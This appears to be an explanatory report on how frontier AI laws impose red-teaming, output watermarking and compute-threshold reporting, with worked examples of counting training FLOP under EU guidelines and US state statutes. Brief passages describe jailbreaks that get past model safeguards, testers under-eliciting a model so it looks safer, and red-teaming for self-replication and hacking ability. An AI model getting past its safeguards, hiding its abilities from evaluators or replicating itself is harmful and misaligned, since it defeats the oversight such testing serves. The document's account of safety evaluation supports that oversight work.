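# Technical requirements for red-teaming, watermarking and compute-threshold reporting for frontier AI models

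## Three technical duties and the laws that impose them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, governments have imposed three technical requirements on their developers. Developers must attack their own models to find out what harm they could do, a practice called red-teaming. They must mark their models' output in a way software can read, so that others can tell an AI produced it. Developers who use more than a set number of computing operations to train a model also face stricter rules and, in some places, must notify a regulator.

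Red-teaming, watermarking and compute-threshold reporting rely on techniques from different parts of computer science. Most laws impose only one or two of these duties, but the European Union's AI Act imposes all three.

### How developers train and run a model

A large language model is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are random before training. Software splits an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a program measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens in a stage called pre-training. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no consistent tendency to answer a question or to decline one.

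Those habits come from further training. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a human rater or a scoring program rewards the better attempts. Most refusals of dangerous requests come from this training. The developer then freezes the weights and runs the model for users. The model takes in the user's text as tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

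Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), such as a single addition or multiplication. The European threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the usual American one is 10^26. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second without pause would take about 317 years to reach the European threshold. Ten thousand such chips would take under twelve days, or about a month at 40 per cent of their peak speed, which is closer to what real training runs achieve. Reaching the American threshold would take ten times as long.

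Legislators chose compute as a proxy for danger because developers can plan and log it, whereas no one knows a model's abilities until someone tests them. People disagree about how well compute predicts danger.

### What testing and marking involve

Red-teaming covers two jobs that are easily confused. One is testing whether a model can do something dangerous at all, such as help a person make a pathogen or break into a network. The other is testing whether its safeguards work, meaning its refusal training and the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. An input that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak.

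Safeguards interfere with tests of a model's abilities, because a refusal hides what the model could have done. Developers therefore often give government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the May 2026 notice of the latest testing agreements from NIST, the US standards institute. Testers also have to draw out the most a model can do, using better prompts, tools and repeated attempts. They call this elicitation, and putting too little effort into it makes a model look safer than it is.

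Marking has its own vocabulary. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the new European duty, describes the mechanisms that detectors look for:

- Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record of origin attached to the file, usually in the industry's C2PA format. Infostart compares it to a birth certificate.
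- A watermark sits in the content itself. For images and sound, software such as Google DeepMind's SynthID makes tiny changes to pixels or audio frequencies that people cannot see or hear.
- A text watermark works at the moment when the software picks the next token. A secret key tilts the choice slightly towards some words over others, and a detector with the same key can find the tilt in the statistics of the finished text.

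Infostart reports that the image pattern survives cropping and compression, but that light rewording can remove the text pattern. These claims about error rates need numbers. A detector can miss marked content or wrongly flag unmarked content, and the share of unmarked content it flags is its false positive rate. This is the rate that matters to a student whose teacher runs an essay through a detector.

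### From promises to statutes

Model testing and the marking of AI-generated content first appeared together in voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made at the White House on 21 July 2023. The companies agreed to have internal and external testers examine their models before release, and to develop watermarks or similar ways to show that AI had generated a piece of audio or video. The commitments applied to models more powerful than those already on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, but did not set a compute threshold.

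President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to report to the federal government on the training, the security of the weights and the results of red-team tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also told the Commerce Department to work on guidance for watermarking. It therefore covered all three subjects, but only the reporting requirement bound companies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the policy archive that holds AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists it as defunct. The 10^26 threshold remains in California and New York statutes.

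The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, made all three duties binding law. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing. Article 50 covers marking and has no compute threshold. Providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, must build in a machine-readable mark, while deployers, who use the system professionally, must put visible labels on deepfakes and some published text. Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, warns its clients that a company that builds another firm's model into a chatbot under its own brand may well count as a provider.

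### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Testing | Marking | Compute trigger | Date of effect | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 55 | Model evaluation with documented adversarial testing | None | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | None | Machine-readable marks on text, images, audio and video; visible labels on deepfakes and some text | None | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
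| California SB 53 | Public framework on how the developer assesses catastrophic risk | None | 10^26 FLOP; stricter tier above $500 million revenue | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 942, amended by AB 853 | None | Images, video and audio; text exempt | None; over 1 million monthly users | August 2026 | $5,000 per violation per day |
| New York RAISE Act | Public framework and pre-release transparency report | None | 10^26 operations, fine-tuning included; stricter tier above $500 million revenue | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
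| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California, plus independent compliance audits | None | See statute | Start of 2027 | See statute |
| China's labelling measures | None | Visible labels and labels in file metadata; watermarks encouraged | None | 1 September 2025 | Through existing laws |
| US government testing agreements | Government evaluation before and after release | None | None | August 2024; extended May 2026 | None (voluntary) |
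| US Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days' early government access | None | None; classified cyber benchmark | Signed 2 June 2026 | None (voluntary) |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside auditor, board review | None | None; six signatories | Signed 29 September 2026 | None (voluntary) |

Several entries have changed since October. The European marking duty has applied to older systems since 2 December, when a four-month grace period ended. These systems include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, according to the Swedish news report *2 december* (Dagens PS, 2026). Fines for marking failures can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The larger figures of €35 million and 7 per cent that circulated the same week apply to a separate ban on sexual deepfakes.

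New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January. From that date, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general created a unit to lead her office's enforcement of the Act (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026). The details for Illinois in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

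Whether these state laws survive depends partly on Congress. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would use the same 10^26 threshold. Its original text would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published an outline of a rewrite that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The other sponsor, a Republican, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy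 Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

Federal testing is voluntary in the meantime. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The June order also lets developers offer the government early access to a model. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that a classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify. The criterion is therefore measured capability rather than compute. The order may not be read as authorising compulsory licensing. Officials had finished the framework by 3 August but gave CBS News no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

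OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page September accord. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December the companies set deadlines under the accord, agreeing to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also tests by agreement with the developers, though eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the responsible minister has not ruled out legislation.

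### Law, code and standard

Laws create the duties and fines but rarely specify much technical detail. Article 50 requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", and leaves the choice of method open. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not specify how many attempts are needed, who should make them or what access they should have.

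Two EU codes of practice fill that gap, one on the safety of general-purpose models (2025) and one on marking (2026). Both are voluntary, and companies sign them to have an accepted way of showing that they obey the law. The codes are much more detailed than the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) points out that the safety code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of model access for the evaluations the Act requires. The marking code generally requires signed metadata and a watermark together to meet the Act's requirement for robust marks.

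Signing the safety code does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies with the Act. CSET (2025), the Georgetown University research centre, wrote that signing brings a "presumption of conformity", but Article 55 reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Until such a standard exists, providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, which is a weaker position. The marking code is no safe harbour either, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), because national authorities can still investigate what a signatory has actually built. C2PA is an industry standard, a shared file format that lets one company's software read another's records, and using it carries no legal presumption by itself.

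Companies may also refuse to sign the safety code. Meta did, so it has to show the Commission by other means that it meets the same obligations. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines under which such a company should expect more requests for information and model access.

Legislators have decent reasons to keep technical details out of the statute. Attack methods and watermarks change within months, and amending an EU regulation takes far longer. The Commission and its advisory AI Board also concluded, as Faegre Drinker reports, that no single marking technique yet meets all four of the Act's requirements, so a statute that named one would have required a technique known to fall short. The drawback is that regulated companies have a large say in the details. California's SB 53 goes further by making each large developer write and publish its own safety framework. The developer can then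 be fined for breaking that framework, as Kodama and Chen explain, but a vague framework is harder to break.

The effect of each duty depends largely on what is measured, how well, and who besides the company can check the result. Compute is counted from the developer's own records, and outsiders can mostly only estimate it. Red-teaming measures the rate of successful attacks under a given budget, and repeating the measurement requires access to the model. Marks should be the easiest to verify because the European code requires signatories to offer detection tools, generally free of charge, but a regulator still has to run them. In Sweden, the telecoms authority's mandate to check marking ends on 31 December 2026, and Dagens PS found no mention of AI Act supervision in the instructions for the agency replacing the authority.

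## The European 10^25 line: how training compute is counted

The AI Act sets its compute threshold in one sentence and gives almost no rules for counting compute towards it. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, includes compute from work meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". A developer needs more detail to tell whether its model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP or 1.1 × 10^25. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (C(2025) 5045, published 18 July 2025) provide most of that detail, chiefly in an annex on training compute.

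The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that counts differently should expect the Commission to dispute its count. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), lists the July 2025 edition and no amendments. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, has since added a list of frequently asked questions. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers where those discussions fall short.

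### A line at 10^23 and another at 10^25

The lower line helps determine whether a model is "general-purpose". The Act defines that term by breadth of ability, but the Commission concluded that no one could list all the tasks such a model must perform, so it uses training compute as a proxy. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text.

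Training a model with one billion parameters on a large body of data typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the consultation draft of April 2025 had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its small reference models, which academics and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover. Many models still exceed the higher figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

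The criterion can wrongly include or exclude a model, and the Commission allows for both errors. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech exceeds the criterion's compute threshold and produces text, but it is not general-purpose because it does only one narrow job. A music generator or image-sharpening program above the threshold would be excluded for the same reason. A model below the threshold would still be general-purpose if it were broadly capable.

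The upper line is the 10^25 FLOP set in the Act. Models above it are presumed to pose systemic risk because they are presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission interprets "most advanced" as a standard that rises as models improve, but the 10^25 figure changes only if the Commission amends it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Until then, the presumption will cover more and more models that are some way behind the best, and their developers will have to argue that it should not apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

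### Notifying the Commission and rebutting the presumption

A developer can owe a notification before it crosses the line, because the two-week deadline also runs from the day it learns that it will cross. Developers reserve their chips well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify then if the estimate is over the line. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) judged in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer would typically know it will cross one to three weeks before that run. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published the study, though its conclusions are the authors' own. If developers notified only once they had crossed the line, the regulator would get little advance warning. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, and a cluster of that size running at 40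 per cent of peak speed performs 10^25 operations in about 18 days.

A developer whose estimate is below the line must keep tracking the model's training compute. The European Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after the large pre-training run starts, including training after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore cross the line a year later through further training, and the two-week notification period starts when the developer knows it will.

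The notification must give the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the developer reached it, including any approximations. Developers send it through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the company.

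A developer that thinks the presumption is wrong for its model can contest it in the notification, but it bears the burden of proof. The most natural argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer should supply benchmark results, or forecasts if training has not finished, and the European Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, number of parameters and training techniques. Officials also consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.2 × 10^25 presumably has an easier case than one at 10^26.

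The Commission does not accept the argument that a model poses no systemic risk because its developer's safeguards have reduced the risk, since someone still has to assess and maintain those safeguards. A company that uses refusal training, for example, still has a duty to test it.

The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If it plans to reject the arguments, it must send the developer a draft decision and hear the developer's reply. If it accepts them, the extra duties end on the day the developer learns of the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

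### What goes into the total

For a model below the systemic-risk class, training compute means only the operations that directly contribute to updating its parameters. To determine whether a model belongs in that class, the developer must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, so the same model can have two correct totals.

| Work | Counts towards 10^25? | Reason |
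|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | It updates the parameters directly |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including rejected samples | Yes | The developer needed the whole batch to find the samples it kept |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges or starts from | Yes | The new model inherits the results of that training |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
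| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training a parent model that the new model learns to imitate (distillation) | No | No one can tell how much of the parent's compute carries over |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No | Their contribution is equally hard to attribute |
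| Repeating intermediate calculations to save memory | No | The repetition adds nothing to the model |

The Commission gives no reasons for the last three exclusions. Erben and colleagues explain the exclusion of parent and auxiliary models. They found no reliable way to convert the compute used for one model into an improvement in another.

They would have gone further and excluded all reusable synthetic data, arguing that it resembles human-written text and that an auditor would struggle to identify it. They conceded that recital 111 supports the opposite view. The Commission chose to count private synthetic data and exempt public synthetic data. Oddly, this means a data set apparently stops counting if the developer publishes it.

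Distillation leaves a larger gap. A company could train a parent model with 10^26 FLOP, then use it to teach a smaller model whose counted compute stays below 10^25. The compute the parent uses to generate private training data would count toward the smaller model's total, but the compute used to train the parent would not. If the smaller model matched the best models, the Commission would have to rely on its power to designate it.

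For merged models, the European Commission asks for the compute behind the combined weights but does not explain how to count training that the models share. Suppose a developer merges two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, and 5 × 10^24 of each total comes from the same base model. Adding the two totals gives 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the line. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once, which gives 7 × 10^24. Their method seems better because the developer trained the base model only once.

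The developer must believe, in its best judgement, that its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent, and must document its assumptions and uncertainties. A reported 2.3 × 10^25 could therefore mean anything from about 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25, all above the threshold. The margin matters more for a model with an estimate of 8 × 10^24, because the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25. The annex has no special rule for estimates whose margin straddles the threshold.

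### Counting by hardware

Developers may use any method that meets the 30 per cent standard. The European Commission describes two, and the hardware method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the running time in seconds and H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s. U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve. If the cluster changes size during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds up the results. If the cluster mixes different types of chip, the developer uses a weighted average of their peak speeds.

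A cluster of 4,875 H100 chips running for 60 days uses 7.02 million chip-hours, or about 2.53 × 10^10 chip-seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so at full speed the cluster would perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations. But chips lose time waiting for data and for each other, and Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation for language models between 20 and 60 per cent.

| Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Presumed systemic risk? |
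|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0 × 10^24 | No |
| 30% | 7.5 × 10^24 | No |
| 40% | 10^25 (9.998 × 10^24 before rounding) | Borderline |
| 50% | 1.25 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 60% | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |

The chips and the 60 days are the same in every row, so the assumed utilisation determines the model's legal class. The developer must predict utilisation for the first estimate, which is due before training, and can read the actual figure from its own records only afterwards. A company that planned for 35 per cent would expect 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP and have nothing to notify. If its engineers then reached 45 per cent, the same 60 days would produce 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company would have to notify the Commission partway through training.

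The Commission's examples assume 50 per cent utilisation. One is an image generator whose training took 200,000 chip-hours on the A100, an older Nvidia chip with an assumed peak of 300 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The total is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the 10^23 line for general-purpose models. At 46 per cent utilisation, the total would fall below that line.

A chip has several peak speeds, because it calculates faster with shorter, less precise numbers. The 8-bit format typically runs about twice as fast as the 16-bit one. The European Commission counts every operation equally whatever the format, but developers must use the peak speed for the format they trained in. A team that trained in 8-bit and measured its utilisation against the 8-bit peak, but entered the 16-bit peak in the formula, would report about half the true figure.

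### Counting by architecture

The architecture method ignores the chips and counts the arithmetic the model requires. For a large dense transformer, the standard design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting a token (the forward pass) takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) takes about four.

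Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives a training compute of 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European threshold, so no plausible error would bring it below the line. Because Meta released the model before August 2025, the company has until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

Because the formula multiplies parameters by training tokens, a small model can require more training compute than a larger one. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and makes it the only one of the two above the general-purpose line.

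Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few specialised parts of the network. Erben and colleagues therefore replace P with the number of active parameters, those that work on a given token. For a model with one trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and 15 trillion training tokens, the active count gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the line. Using the total by mistake would give 9 × 10^25. With that much data, a model crosses 10^25 once it has more than about 111 billion active parameters, however many it has in all.

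Reinforcement learning requires another change to the usual formula, because the model generates its own training material. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, about two operations per active parameter, while training on it takes six. If the developer trains on everything the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the compute, but developers often discard most of the output, which raises that share. The European Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples, trains on the best ten and must count the compute for all 100. If the samples are equally long, generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60, so applying the usual formula to only the ten selected samples would miss 77 per cent of the total. Generation takes more compute than training when the model generates more than three samples for each one used.

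Search can push the ratio much higher. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to explore possible futures before each move and about 10^11 to learn from the result, a ratio of more than 500 to one. They would count all of these operations, because the positions depended on the model's state at that moment and had little value for training any other model.

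For some time these later stages were too small to affect a model's legal class. By the study's rough estimate, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about one per cent of its pre-training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, the study cites an estimate of about 20 per cent of total compute. If later stages took the same share, a model whose pre-training used 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP would finish at 1.06 × 10^25, above the threshold.

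### Where the two methods fail

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, mainly because it captures all the computation the chips performed, whatever the training technique, and does not require the developer to reveal its architecture. But the method cannot distinguish between two kinds of work that share a chip, so they advised against excluding particular techniques from the total, because a developer might need separate machines to measure the excluded work. The Commission's list has several such exclusions, so a developer that evaluates a model on its training cluster has to work out how much to subtract.

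Mixed number formats cause similar problems when several models share the chips. The study suggests using the peak speed of the shortest format, which may overstate the total. The chip count also fluctuates at the largest scale. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, something breaks about every 30 minutes, so the study suggests reporting averages rather than a log for every chip.

The hardware method also covers only machines the developer controls, so it doesn't work when a company pays to generate private training data with a competitor's model over the internet. The architecture method may not work either, because the competitor may not disclose how many parameters its model has. The Commission still counts the compute used to generate that data, and the company can only make an informed guess at the amount.

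The architecture method becomes inaccurate when compute depends on more than the number of parameters and tokens. Transformers compare each token with earlier ones, so the compute per token grows with the length of the text. This made little difference for Llama 3.1 405B, since only about five per cent of training used very long texts. A detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 3.8 × 10^25 from the simple formula. The authors warn that training mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens would require the detailed calculation.

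The European Commission tries to exclude such cases in a footnote that limits the formula to "large" models, defined as those with a number of parameters well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. This test excludes practically nothing, because a model with one billion parameters would pass it even with an input of several billion tokens.

Some image models are another exception because they apply the same parameters repeatedly across a picture, so the compute depends on the picture's size. The formula also needs adjusting when a developer freezes part of a model and trains the rest, for example to add vision to a language model. Erben and colleagues count about four operations instead of six for each frozen parameter.

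Their argument is weaker for models that use one-bit numbers. They suggest that the six in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such models, which would put almost all of them below the line. But they derive that figure from the energy each operation consumes, and using less energy per operation does not reduce the number of operations. A developer could not easily reconcile the figure with the Commission's rule that every operation counts equally.

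The study applied both methods to 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information, and the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. With a gap of that size, a developer could get 8 × 10^24 FLOP from one method and 1.12 × 10^25 from the other, and only the second figure would trigger the presumption. The study recommends that developers report both estimates and use their geometric mean, which would be 9.5 × 10^24 here. The Commission lets developers choose one method, so this developer can report the lower figure if it honestly considers that the better estimate.

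The two estimates can also agree closely and both be wrong. Engineers commonly measure utilisation by comparing the tokens processed per second with the most the chips could process given the model's architecture, so an error in the assumed number of operations per token can affect both estimates. Outsiders have more difficulty checking a developer's figure because they have neither the logs nor the architecture.

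### When another company modifies the model

Companies often train a finished model further for their own purposes. The European Commission did not want every one of them to take on a developer's duties, so it set another indicative threshold. A company becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

The threshold for modifications is a fraction of the original model's training compute because training a larger model on the same data takes proportionally more compute. A fixed number would have covered small changes to large models and missed large changes to small ones. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, equivalent to training the whole model on a further 5.2 trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the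 criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

A modifier that crosses the threshold on a general-purpose model without systemic risk needs to cover only the modification in its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the new version does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and carry out the full programme of evaluation, risk reduction and incident reporting. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such extensive retraining will change the risks.

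The modifier often does not know how much compute the original model's training used, because the developer never published the figure. If the modifier cannot estimate the figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original is a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP when it is not.

These fallback figures are never higher than the real ones for models above the relevant line, and they can be far lower. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just short of the systemic-risk presumption. A company that knows this can use 3 × 10^24 FLOP before it becomes a provider, while one that doesn't know and can't estimate it reaches the threshold after about one-ninetieth of that amount. Small firms that build on models whose training compute is undisclosed therefore have good reason to ask for the number, although the original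 developer decides whether to share it.

The same example also shows a gap in the other direction, since a model can apparently cross the 10^25 line without anyone having to give notification. If the better-informed company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the combined training reaches 1.1 × 10^25. The company is not the provider under the indicative test because it stayed under a third. The extra compute does not count towards the original developer's total because that developer did not do the extra training. The Commission could still find the change significant enough to make the company a provider, or designate the model, but only if it learned that the model existed.

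## The American 10^26 line: whether compute picks out the right models

The American threshold began as a stopgap. Executive Order 14110 asked the Commerce Department to collect reports on "dual-use foundation models", which it defined largely by their capabilities. A model qualified if it was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Models with safeguards still qualified. A company can't apply that definition to a model it hasn't trained yet, so the order told the department to set technical conditions and update them regularly. Until it did, the order set the threshold at 10^26 operations in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

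The order did not explain either number. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that no government with a compute threshold has justified the figure it chose. In July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, according to Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. The line therefore sat just above the largest known models, which suggests it was meant to catch the next generation.

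### The reports Commerce planned to collect

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The bureau had sent known developers a mandatory survey that January, and the rule would have made it quarterly.

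A company would have had to notify the bureau if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring a computing cluster with fast internal networking and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, or if it planned to do either within six months. Reaching that peak would take about 101,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit peak speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

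After a notification, the bureau would have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions would have covered its training plans, the ownership and protection of the weights, and red-team results on four dangers:

- helping non-state actors obtain biological weapons
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- influencing real or virtual events
- self-replication

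It expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If all 15 had reported, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one person's work.

The proposal counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the European formula does. It defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but applied the threshold to each "training run". A developer that trained a model in two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations might have argued that neither crossed the threshold, whereas the European Commission would add the two runs.

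The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal in November 2024, and an automated tracker of Bureau of Industry and Security rules shows no final version. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. By then, another Biden-era regulation used the same kind of compute test to restrict exports of model weights, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration abandoned that rule too, leaving compute thresholds to the states.

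### The state definitions

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model and must report critical safety incidents. Only "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also write and publish a safety framework.

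New York's RAISE Act has the same compute line and revenue figure and also counts fine-tuning, and Illinois SB 315 resembles the California law.

SB 53 does not make clear whether fine-tuning a frontier model counts as training one. Suppose a small company takes an openly available model that used 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^24. In Europe the company would become the provider of a new model only if it used about a third of the original compute, or 6.7 × 10^25. SB 53 has no such fraction, and its total includes the original run, so the small company's version also exceeds 10^26. It is debatable whether the company has "trained" a frontier model in the statute's sense, and a court might well decide that it has not. If it has, the revenue test still keeps it out of the stricter tier.

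Revenue is little guide to how dangerous a model is. The test mainly protects small companies from compliance costs they can't afford, and it rests on the assumption that dangerous models come from companies with large sales.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, give the fullest defence of compute thresholds. Their argument depends on three correlations. Models trained with more compute make fewer errors when predicting text, models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. The correlations are imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They think regulators should use it anyway, because every better proxy is much harder to measure.

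Compute is a single number that a developer can easily calculate and can estimate before training starts, so a regulator can ask for precautions while they still matter, such as protecting the weights from theft during the run. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute to stay below it usually ends up with a worse model, and a cloud provider can check usage without seeing the model's design. A company can evade a benchmark threshold more easily by making its model do badly on the benchmark.

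A compute threshold also spares small developers, at least for a while. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour. They call that price optimistic, and their totals look low even at that price, since 10^26 operations at 40 per cent utilisation take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $126 million.

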